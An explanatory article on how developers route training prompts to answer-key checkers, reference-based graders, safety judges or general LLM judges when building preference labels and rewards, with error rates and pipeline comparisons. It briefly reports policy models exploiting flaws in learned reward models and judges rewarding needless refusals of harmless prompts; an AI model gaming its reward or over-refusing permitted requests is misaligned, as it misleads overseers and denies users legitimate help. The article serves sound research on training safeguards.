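# Routing prompts to different judges when labelling preference data: multiple-choice extraction, reference-based grading and safety review

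## What is preference labelling, and what does it mean to route prompts to different judges?

Preference labelling is a step in training a language model in which the developer obtains a label recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect thousands of these labels because much of what people want from a response, such as tact or the right amount of detail, is easier to recognise by comparing responses than to write down as a rule.

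Preference labelling comes late in training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it on example conversations so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. The preference labels then influence how the model answers, so it matters who or what assigns them. In the simplest setup, a single judge compares every pair of answers. Some developers instead route prompts, which means sorting them by type and sending each type to a judge suited to it.

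### One prompt, from response to trained model

Suppose the prompt is a word problem. Molly pays $25 for a haircut and adds a 15% tip; how much does she spend? The right answer is $28.75. The policy model, which is the language model in training, writes four responses:

- A works out the tip and gives $28.75.
- B gives $28.75 and nothing else.
- C gives $3.75, which is the tip alone.
- D adds 15 dollars instead of 15% and gives $40, with a long explanation.

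Four responses make six possible pairs, and the number grows quickly: Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, had nine responses and so 36 pairs for each prompt. (Only one of the nine came from the policy model itself. Other models wrote the rest.)

A judge then labels the pairs. The judge is whatever assigns the label, whether a person, a program, a language model with instructions in its prompt, or a classifier built for the purpose. A good judge would prefer A and B to C and D, and might prefer A to B because A shows its working. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair.

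Next the developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual mathematics. If r(A) and r(C) are the scores of two responses, the reward model's probability that A is the better one is

P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(C)))

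Training lowers a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. If A is the labelled winner and scores two points above C, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the judge had wrongly picked C, the penalty would be 2.13, and training would push A's score down and C's up. The reward model never receives the stored answer of $28.75, so at this stage it can learn about right and wrong sums only from the labels.

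Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that a policy model can over-optimise it.

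Not every developer follows all of these stages. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy model directly on the stored pairs, making the winner more likely relative to the loser, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Other developers use reinforcement learning without stored pairs. A judge scores each new response during training, and that score is the reward.

When the judge in that last arrangement checks responses against an answer key or a set of tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the common form, in which the policy model writes a group of responses to one prompt, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm favours the responses that beat the group's average. The judge's mistakes are a greater risk here than in labelling because they affect the update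 directly, with no reward model in between, and because the judge has to score responses that did not exist when it was last tested.

### Human feedback and AI feedback

The responses are compared by people in human feedback and by a language model in AI feedback. Lambert traces the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses. The training that follows can be the same in both cases, because a reward model is trained on the labels without any information about their source.

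The main attraction of using a language model as the judge is cost. Li and colleagues put the price of labelling one pair at ¥6.3 with three human annotators, while a language model labelled all nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32. In the experiments of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), policy models trained with AI feedback performed about as well as those trained with human feedback on summarising and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Most of what a judge needs for those tasks is in the text it is given. For the question about Molly's haircut, the judge also has to know, or work out, that the answer is $28.75.

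A program that compares an answer with a stored one doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has no preference of its own, but somebody had to supply the stored answer, and if that answer is wrong, the program will grade every response against it.

### Three prompts and three routes

A route is the judging procedure for one type of prompt. The router is the step that decides a prompt's type, and so its route. It can be as simple as a tag identifying the dataset the prompt came from. Three routes recur, and *HRLAIF* is an early paper that describes all three.

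The first example prompt is a multiple-choice question: which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis, (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen or (D) helium? The dataset stores the correct answer, B. The judge has to work out which letter the response gives as its answer, perhaps from several sentences of discussion, and compare it with the stored letter.

The haircut problem goes to a judge that compares the response's final answer with a reference answer, a known correct answer stored with the prompt (sometimes called a golden answer or ground truth). The judge may be a rule-based checker, which is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, or a model-based verifier, which is a language model that decides whether the two agree. Either can easily handle "$28.75", but a program that only matches strings could wrongly reject "Twenty-eight dollars and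 seventy-five cents".

The third prompt, "How can I read my flatmate's private messages without her finding out?", is a request for something harmful. It has no stored answer because there are many acceptable ways to decline or redirect the person. A safety judge decides whether the response is harmful. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for example, the judge must consider only what the response supplies and ignore the intent of the request. Under those rules, usable instructions are still harmful if they begin with a warning, but repeating the harmful goal without offering any help does not count as harm.

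Other prompts stay with a general judge, a language model with one all-purpose instruction to compare responses. An example from Zeng and colleagues is a student who wants help with an email to a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that "Professors have to deal with it." The two are easy to compare, though no answer key could cover this prompt. For open prompts in reinforcement learning, Lambert also describes rubrics, lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. If the prompt asks for five museum artefacts from different cultures, the criteria can include that the response lists five and that their cultures differ.

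The general judge compares two responses, whereas the judges on the other routes can mark each response separately as pass or fail. The developer can turn these marks into preference pairs by ranking a response that passed above one that failed. The haircut problem therefore yields four labels: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. A and B both passed, so their marks don't show which is better. The developer can leave that pair out or ask for a further comparison.

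### False acceptance and false rejection

A pass-or-fail judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is when the judge passes a response it should fail, such as a wrong answer or a harmful response. A false rejection is when it fails a response it should pass, such as a correct answer or a safe response.

Ordinary software can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker that matches strings may make a false rejection by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They also report a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

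If the judge wrongly accepts response D, the $40 answer, then A, B and D pass and only C fails. The labels ranking A and B above C remain, but those ranking A and B above D disappear, and a new label ranks D above C, although both are wrong. No label yet ranks a wrong answer above a right one. The marks alone would produce such a label only if the judge accepted the wrong answer and rejected the right one in the same pair. But if a general judge then ranks the responses that passed, it may well prefer D's long explanation to B's bare $28.75, which would create a label ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

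If the judge wrongly rejected B, it would give B the same grade as C and D, and the new label preferring A to B would train the reward model to treat a terse correct answer as a failure.

In their papers, mathematics researchers call a false acceptance a "false positive", while safety researchers often call the same kind of error a "false negative". The terms differ because "positive" refers to whatever the judge is meant to detect, which is correct answers in mathematics and usually harm in safety.

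| Error | Usual name in mathematics papers | Usual name in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | False positive | False negative |
| False rejection | False negative | False positive |

*TinyV* (2025) aims to reduce false negatives, meaning correct mathematics answers that a checker failed to recognise. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a study of safety judges, the false negative rate is the share of unsafe examples that a judge classified as safe. A developer who pooled the two figures would be combining correct answers that were rejected with unsafe examples that were accepted.

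Each rate also depends on its denominator. *When Do Model Internals Help?* checked its safety judge on 624 responses, and the judge marked 3 of the 366 harmful ones safe and 6 of the 258 safe ones harmful. Both rates are low, so the overall accuracy of 98.6% is a fair description. Overall accuracy is misleading when harmful responses are rare. Human annotators for *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) found harm in only 146 of 5,000 decisions. The automatic grader missed 76 of those 146, about half, and raised 233 false alarms. Its verdicts were still correct about 94% of the time, but a judge that marked everything safe would have been correct 97% of the time.

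Gupta and Joshi note that if the developer wants valid reasoning, accepting a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is also a false acceptance. A response that reached $28.75 through two errors that cancel out would pass a check of the final answer but fail a check of the reasoning.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Label accuracy is the share of preference labels that match careful human labels. With two responses and no ties, guessing gets about half of them right, so an accuracy of 55% is poor. Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when someone repeats a case, swaps the order of the responses or rewords the instruction. It is much easier to measure because it needs no human labels, but high self-consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate.

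A judge can give consistent scores that agree poorly with human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 responses three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One model gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement among the nine human annotators does not explain this, as they correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The more consistent model scored responses an average of 23 points higher than the annotators did, and rerunning it would do little to correct this. Both judges were small models from 2024, so these figures can't be used to estimate how well today's best judges perform, but consistency and agreement with people are separate properties in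 a model of any size.

Larger studies show it as well. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. It also had one of the strongest position biases: the first response's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from 50%, although every pair appeared in both orders. Swapping the responses exposed this bias, which repeating the same question could not have done.

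Swapping the order of the responses does not reveal every judging error. A judge that always prefers the longer response will give the same verdict in either order, and a string-matching checker will reject "0.5" every time if the reference answer is "1/2".

Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, because two opposite verdicts on one pair cannot both be right. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a Qwen 3 judge gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on a common set of chat questions, so at least some of its verdicts on the remaining cases must be wrong. Consistency depends heavily on how much randomness the developer allows in the judge's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at the lowest randomness setting and as little as 70% at a higher one.

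A developer can reduce random variation in a judge's labels by running the judge several times and taking the majority label. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) observes that this does not correct a bias that is consistent across runs. Changing the judge may matter more than rerunning it. In that study, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. The developer needs human labels or a reference answer to decide which judge to believe, because agreement rates alone are not enough.

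## Why does one general judge mislabel some types of prompt?

A general judge that doesn't know the right answer to a problem can base its label on little except the detail, tone and layout of the responses. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues labelled the same prompts with a general judge and with routed procedures, and had people check samples of the labels.

### The Tencent experiment

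The training set had 18,500 prompts, 55% in Chinese and 45% in English. They included open questions, mathematics, multiple choice, reading comprehension and requests that a model should refuse. Each prompt had nine responses, which gives about 666,000 pairs. The general judge, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, was instructed to explain its evaluation and then score each response from 1 to 10, taking into account "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details".

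The judge scored every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the response with the higher average score won. This was a precaution against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge adds two points to whichever response comes first. It might give A 8 and B 7 when A is first, then A 6 and B 9 when B is first. B wins with an average of 8 to A's 7, although A won the first comparison. Averaging works here because both responses received the same bonus.

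To limit position bias, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes keeping a pair only if the judge chose the same winner in both orders, which gives fewer labels but removes pairs where the verdict depended on the order. Position bias is also much weaker in judges that reason before they answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) reversed the order of the responses in difficult pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model answering without reasoning, changed 29.3% of its verdicts, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7%. The two judges that reasoned first changed 1.4% to 2.6%.

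Li and colleagues checked the labels against human judgements on 500 pairs sampled from each main category. The routed procedures used the stored correct answers to label multiple-choice and mathematics prompts, while the general judge labelled the other categories.

| Category | General judge | Routed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
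| Others | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| All | 58.60% | 68.35% |

### How far to trust these figures

With 500 pairs, random guessing would score between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 95% of samples. The general judge scored 48.13% on multiple choice, which is within that range, so its labels there were no better than guesses. Its mathematics score is only just outside that range.

The samples were smaller than 500 because Li and colleagues excluded ties. If all 500 multiple-choice pairs had counted, the accuracy would be a multiple of 0.2%, and 48.13% isn't. If fewer than about 310 mathematics pairs remained, the 55.55% would also be within the range expected from random guessing.

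The ties matter more when comparing the two columns. Under the routed procedure, two responses with wrong final answers tie, so the pair is left out of the calculation. In the haircut example, that would happen to the $3.75 and $40 responses. A general judge would often give them different scores, and its choice would count as right or wrong even though people also have little basis for choosing between them. If a prompt had four correct and five wrong responses, 10 of its 36 pairs would consist of two wrong responses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out doubtful pairs rather than from deciding the same pairs better. Leaving them out is useful in itself, but the two effects can't be separated because the paper reports only percentages, without the number of pairs behind each.

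In discussing the trained model, Li and colleagues attribute a gain of 34.08 percentage points to mathematics, but in their table that is the gain for multiple choice, and the gain for mathematics is 24.45 points. The subtractions in the table are correct, so the mistake is probably in the text.

The "others" category combines reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries, and the general judge did barely better on it than on mathematics. A judge can assess a summary without a stored answer, so not knowing the answer may be only part of the problem. However, the combined figure doesn't show which of the three tasks the judge did badly on. Even after routing, about 32% of all the win-or-lose labels were wrong.

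### When the judge does not know the answer

Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy was low because the judge could not answer some of the questions itself, and because it struggled to solve the problem, check both responses against its solution and then score them, all in sequence. They did not test the two explanations separately, but later experiments come close to doing so.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had three people grade each one. They then gave judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and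 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column supports the first explanation. GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it could not answer, and a correct reference answer almost entirely fixed this. (The difference between 0.28 and 0.14 is within the margin of error, so its own wrong answers may not have made its judging worse.) The left-hand column fits the second explanation. GPT-4o could answer these questions, yet its agreement was only 0.51 until it had its own answer to refer to. Evidently, it did not always solve the problems it could solve while judging.

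Subramanian's results support the same conclusion. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one response is correct and the other isn't, GPT-5.6 was right 84.4% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.1% when it could reason first. Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model, improved from 65.6% to 84.0%. Reasoning adds no new facts to a model, so these gains must come from working through the problem.

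A reference answer can matter more than the strength of the judge. When Krumdick and colleagues had judges grade single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it had written itself. But the reference has to be correct. In a further test, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified did about as well as human-written ones.

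Reference answers are sometimes wrong in practice. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 reference answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3. NVIDIA also found errors in 13 of 30 MT-Bench reference answers.

A reference answer does not help with every prompt. Subramanian tested Kev-4B, a small judge, on prompts with precise instructions about the form of the response. Kev-4B picked the best of four responses 28% of the time with a reference and 50% of the time with a checklist. On prompts that tested whether a response stayed on topic, its accuracy was 70% with a reference and 93% when it compared the responses without one. Attaching a reference to every prompt would therefore improve some labels and worsen others, so developers have good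 reason to sort the prompts first.

### Detail and style

Li and colleagues observed that their judge tended to prefer the more detailed and stylistically appealing response. Their instruction may have contributed, because in it they asked the judge to rate the level of detail.

Changing the instruction probably wouldn't remove the preference. Subramanian told every judge to put correctness first and not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone. The judges that generate text were still 8.7 to 19.2 percentage points less accurate when the more elaborate response was the worse one than when it was the better one. For Kev-4B the difference was 26 points. The difference disappeared when Kev-4B only had to decide whether a final answer agreed with a reference.

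Tone had a larger effect. Subramanian tested judges on pairs in which the better response had been rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad, and the text-generating judges kept only 9% to 42% of their original verdicts. Yet when two of those judges, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared each rewrite with its original, they agreed that most rewrites left the final answer and the substance unchanged. Some of these reversals are defensible, because an angry tone is a fault in an assistant's response. The roughly 30% of verdicts that changed when a response contained fake citations are harder to defend.

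Judges also favour their own responses. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges marked more incorrect responses as correct when they had written those responses themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference too. ChatGPT wrote some of the responses in the Tencent experiment, so gpt-3.5-turbo may have been grading its own work.

### How much of the gap remains with current judges

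Results from 2024 depended heavily on which model did the judging. NVIDIA compared a prompted language model with a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. On hard chat pairs, where the difference between the responses is difficult to see, the prompted judge scored 54% and the reward model 87%. NVIDIA then used the reward model for later rounds of labelling. But NVIDIA's report doesn't name the prompted judge, and it lists GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models with scores of 60% to 81% in the same category. The 54% score shows that this judge was weak, but it is a poor guide to prompted judges in general.

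By 2025, mathematics was no longer the obvious weak point. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on prompts with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. These are the results for two leading models of the time.

| What the judge had to recognise | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Appropriate refusal or compliance | 88.1% | 89.5% |
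| A response that stays on topic | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Obedience to a precise instruction | 61.9% | 41.9% |

Choosing the good response from four is harder than choosing it from two, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Tencent's. A judge with an independent 85% chance of preferring the good response to each of three bad ones would pick it only 61% of the time. The order of the domains is still informative. Both models did worst on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check perfectly.

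The two models also have different strengths, with Gemini ahead on mathematics and Claude on factual accuracy. *RankJudge* (2026), however, found broadly the same ranking of 21 judges in every domain. The results probably differ because *RankJudge* varies the subject of the conversations, while *RewardBench 2* varies what the judge has to look for. If so, a developer choosing a judge should consider the kind of check a prompt needs more than its topic.

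The best judges now label most questions with a definite answer correctly. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) lists the subjects in JudgeBench as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% overall, and between 92% and 98% on each of the four sources of questions. Subramanian also cites an earlier result of 93.1% for GPT-6. Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1% when answering without reasoning, so a developer who uses a cheaper judge can still get many wrong labels.

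Cost is the stronger argument for reference answers today. In one of Subramanian's tests, judges had to find a correct response among 16. GPT-5.6 with reasoning succeeded on 91.2% of prompts, at about 8.3 cents per prompt. Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing text, only had to decide whether each response agreed with one solution GPT-5.6 had already produced for the problem. It succeeded on 90.8% of prompts, at about half a cent per prompt.

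Judges are less accurate when there is no final answer to compare. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had judges mark 200 written proofs as pass or fail. The best inexpensive judge agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of them, and the frontier models were not measurably better. Tests can show whether code works, but developers also care about other qualities. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with developers' preferences less well than people did in code completion, code editing and chat about code.

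### Doubtful labels in published datasets

Better judges don't correct the labels in published datasets that people still use. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the labelled winner scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The four included UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and HelpSteer, whose labels come from average ratings. The fifth contains only code and had fewer disagreements, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to see.

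The 20% to 30% of pairs on which the reward model and the original judge disagree are not necessarily mislabelled. Some contain two nearly identical responses, and in others the reward model may be wrong. The reward model had no reference answers, so it could also share the original judge's bias toward detail and style, and the two would then agree on wrong labels.

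## How does a pipeline decide which judge a prompt gets?

Developers normally determine a prompt's type before the policy model answers it. They can take the type from the prompt's source dataset, infer it from other data stored with the prompt, have a language model classify the prompt, or train a router on the results of earlier routing choices. Many pipelines combine these methods.

### The dataset a prompt came from

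Many datasets contain only one kind of prompt. Every item in GSM8K is a school mathematics problem with a known answer, so a developer can assign a type to all 7,473 training prompts by tagging the dataset once. Li and colleagues appear to have worked this way. They collected open datasets in named categories and wrote separate judging instructions for multiple choice and mathematics. Open datasets usually include the correct answers, and people can write answers in advance for private datasets. Routing raised the cost from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt.

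*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, divides prompts into five tasks that do not overlap. Each task has a reward model and further judges that catch the reward model's known mistakes.

| Task | Source of prompts | Reward model | Main judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | UltraChat, LMSys-55k, XSTest, TriviaQA, ARC | Helpfulness | A classifier for needless refusals; a language model that checks facts |
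| Instruction following | Prompts written by a language model | Helpfulness | A program that checks exact instructions |
| Mathematics and code | MATH, GSM8K, Aqua, APPS | Helpfulness | A program that compares answers or runs tests |
| Engagement | LMSys-1M | Engagement | None specific to the task |
| Harmful intent | Prompts used to train the safety reward model | Safety | LlamaGuard2, a safety classifier |

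Xu and colleagues used only three reward models because they found that helpfulness in chat, instruction following and reasoning were related, and they expected one model trained on all three to do better than separate models.

These tasks depend more on which dataset a prompt comes from than on the form of the question. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, which had their own route at Tencent. At Meta they belong to general chat, and the fact-checking judge applies only to them and to the trivia questions in TriviaQA. LMSys-55k and LMSys-1M both contain people's conversations with chatbots, but the judge for LMSys-55k prompts scores the response for helpfulness, while the judge for LMSys-1M prompts predicts whether the user would like it.

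Dataset tags work worst for collections of real conversations, because any prompt could ask for arithmetic, a poem or something dangerous. NVIDIA kept potentially unsafe prompts from one such collection in its preference data so that the model could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, but the collection's name doesn't show which prompts those are.

### What the dataset stores with the prompt

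A pipeline can choose a judge based on whether the prompt has a stored answer. In NVIDIA's pipeline, if a prompt has a known answer or a program can check the response, that check decides which response wins the pair. All other prompts go to a model judge.

Under this rule, the subject of a prompt doesn't matter. A GSM8K problem goes to the answer check, but a mathematics problem invented by a language model, with no answer attached, goes to the model judge. If an answer is missing by accident, the prompt also goes to the model judge, and the pipeline might not report an error.

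Later pipelines distinguish between kinds of stored answer. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules check responses to mathematics problems with a fixed answer, and a compiler and test cases check code. If the correct answer is free-form text, a model decides whether the response matches it. For prompts with no definite answer, such as creative writing, the same model receives only the question and the response.

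*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes more than 20 tasks with their own scoring criteria, but only three types of reward:

- Rules score tasks such as following an exact instruction or keeping to a format.
- Where there is a reference answer, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against it. This avoids some of the false rejections that strict rules produce.
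- Where there is no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the response.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a related model that also reads images, uses rules and reference-based judging for tasks such as reading documents and clocks.

The stored information must also match the prompt. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write prompts around exact instructions, and stored each instruction for a checking program to apply. In one of the examples they gave Llama, the instruction is to answer in at least 40 sentences, but the prompt asks for a joke of at least five. The program would fail a six-sentence joke that did what the prompt asked. They generated 30,000 prompts and kept 11,668, dropping those where every sampled response passed the check or none did. That probably removed many such mismatches, since short jokes would all have failed.

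### A language model as the router

Xu and colleagues also suggest giving a language model the definitions of the types and having it sort the prompts. This suits mixed collections and needs no stored answers, but the definitions must separate the types cleanly. The router can also misread a prompt, just as a judge can.

Developers often use such a model to remove prompts instead of sending them to a different judge. For one of Qwen3's early training stages, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed questions whose answers were hard to verify, including those with several sub-questions and requests for general writing. It also tagged each question's subject to keep the mixture balanced.

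*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a small image-reading model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a stricter test in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, verifies each prompt four times. StepFun keeps the prompt for answer-based training only if all four passes agree. A later stage uses prompts chosen because they have no definite answer.

Requiring four passes to agree loses some good prompts. A checkable prompt with an independent 95% chance of being accepted in each pass would be accepted in all four only 81% of the time. Four passes also can't expose an error that GPT-OSS-120B makes every time, and the same model is the verifier during training.

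StepFun's report on a larger model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes the same kind of selection, keeping only unambiguous science questions with a single answer. This filtering reduces routing errors, but it also gives the policy model less training on questions with several parts or several good answers.

### Routers that learn from results

A router can also learn which judge suits a prompt without anyone defining prompt types. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes one that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built to choose between human annotators and a language model.

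The researchers first collected more than 10,000 preference pairs, each labelled by both people and GPT-4. They made datasets with different mixtures of human and AI labels, trained a reward model on each, and measured its score on RewardBench, a standard test. They then fitted a quadratic regression that predicts this score from the number of human-labelled pairs with particular features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. They used the regression to predict the scores of many new mixtures without training on them, and to choose the one with the highest predicted score.

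The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and scored higher than human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label and the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

Training this router requires both kinds of label and many reward models. The router chooses a mixture for its effect on RewardBench, so its success doesn't show that each pair went to the more accurate annotator. Qualities that RewardBench doesn't measure don't influence the choice.

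Other learned routers choose between reward models. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method, LASER, which uses a bandit algorithm. The algorithm selects a reward model, receives feedback only on that choice, and gradually selects the models that do well more often. LASER makes one choice for each batch of prompts, so if a batch contains both a mathematics problem and a harmful request, the same reward model scores both.

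### Published pipelines compared

Prompts without a reference answer can go unscored instead of going to a general judge. *One Model, Two Modes* (November 2026), on image-reading models, divides training prompts into four types: harmful requests, harmless requests that look risky, mathematics problems and general instructions. The general instructions get no reward, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy model's behaviour on them roughly unchanged.

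| Pipeline | What decides the type | Judge with a stored answer or rule | Judge without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Apparently the dataset's category | gpt-3.5-turbo, with the stored answer | gpt-3.5-turbo, with a general instruction; GPT-4 for harm |
| NVIDIA | Whether an answer or checking program exists | The answer or the program | A prompted model, later a reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | The dataset, or a language model | Programs; a language model for facts | A reward model, plus refusal or safety judges |
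| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Whether rules can check the response | Rules, or a model that matches free-form answers | A reward model |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | The task, one of more than 20 | Rules, or a model with the reference answer | A reward model trained on human preferences |
| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | Whether the answer is checkable | Geometric measures, or GPT-OSS-120B | A reward model that compares the response with a stronger model's |
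| *Step 3.5 Flash* | The verifier attached to the prompt | Programs for logic, code and instructions; a model for science and mathematics | A reward model that compares the response with a fixed one; a list of criteria for research reports |
| *One Model, Two Modes* | The type of training data | An answer check for mathematics | A safety judge for risky-looking prompts; no reward for general ones |

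Most of these pipelines divide prompts mainly by whether they have a checkable answer. Multiple choice has largely disappeared as a separate type, presumably because a judge that can compare free-form answers can also compare letters. Neither Qwen3's list of target abilities nor the reward system in *Step 3.5 Flash* has a category for harmful prompts, which are more prominent in papers about safety training.

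### From stored pairs to scoring during training

Li and colleagues and NVIDIA judged responses in advance and stored the results as pairs. The other pipelines in the table score new responses during training. The router can still assign prompts to judges in advance, because the prompts are known before training starts, but the judge has to score far more responses. Li and colleagues had 166,500 responses to judge. The answer-based stage for STEP3-VL ran for 600 rounds, each with 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, or about 4.9 million responses.

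Developers have a strong reason to score responses with programs where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, notes that a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, while a policy model can find and exploit the flaws in a learned reward model. It advises readers to "make the task verifiable if you possibly can", which helps explain why developers filter their prompts so heavily.

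A general judge must be adapted to score responses individually. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the reward model compares each new response with one fixed response to the same prompt, and its confidence that the new response is better becomes the score. A response with invented citations gets zero regardless of the comparison.

Some pipelines use both programs and language models to score responses. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by querying a sports database. If a reference query exists, a program checks whether the policy model's query returns equivalent results. For open-ended analysis, a language model judges the work three times, and the reward is the share of those judgments that are passes.

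The developer must also decide what happens when a judge fails to return a verdict. With stored pairs, the developer can leave out the affected pair. *Sports Agent* instead scores the failed verdict as zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a judge that grades from 1 to 5, and counts an error as a 5 on a harmful prompt and a 1 on a harmless one. Both scores give zero reward, so a good response is treated as if the judge had wrongly rejected it.

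### Prompts that fit two types

Suppose a prompt is a multiple-choice question: which product gives off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach, (A) ammonia, (B) table salt, (C) olive oil or (D) sugar? One response answers "A" and warns against mixing the two. The other declines to answer. On the multiple-choice route, the first response wins because it gives the stored letter. A good safety judge would pass both responses, since the warning is common household advice, so that route would produce no label. An overcautious safety judge might fail the first response, and the refusal would win.

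Suppose the question asks which of four chemicals completes a nerve agent. Grading by the answer key still picks the response with the correct letter, although the developer would want a refusal to win.

Using both judges does not solve this on its own. Xu and colleagues require a response to pass every judge for its task. If a task had both an answer key and a safety judge, then on the nerve agent question the correct letter would fail the safety check and a refusal would fail the answer key, so no response would pass. The developer therefore needs a rule for which judge takes priority, for instance that the answer key doesn't apply to prompts marked as dangerous.

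A pipeline can also give a single judge both a risk label and a reference response along with the prompt. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this when evaluating trained models. The judge counts a refusal as a fault if the reference gives a normal answer, but not if the prompt is risky and refusing is correct. For a dangerous multiple-choice question, the stored reference could be a refusal instead of a letter.

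The opposite problem is a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as "How do I kill the lights?" A router that reacts to the word "kill" would send it to the safety route. Xu and colleagues put XSTest, a set of such questions, into general chat, where a separate judge checks for needless refusals.

*DACE* (2026), a method for making models more resistant to adversarial prompts, stores a harmful or harmless label with each starting prompt. The label selects the judge's instruction, so the judge assesses helpfulness instead of harm on prompts labelled harmless. The reward then depends on both the label and whether the model refused. A refusal counts as a success if the prompt is labelled harmful and as over-refusal if it is labelled harmless. If the question about the lights were wrongly labelled harmful, training would reward a refusal even if the judge correctly recognised it as one.

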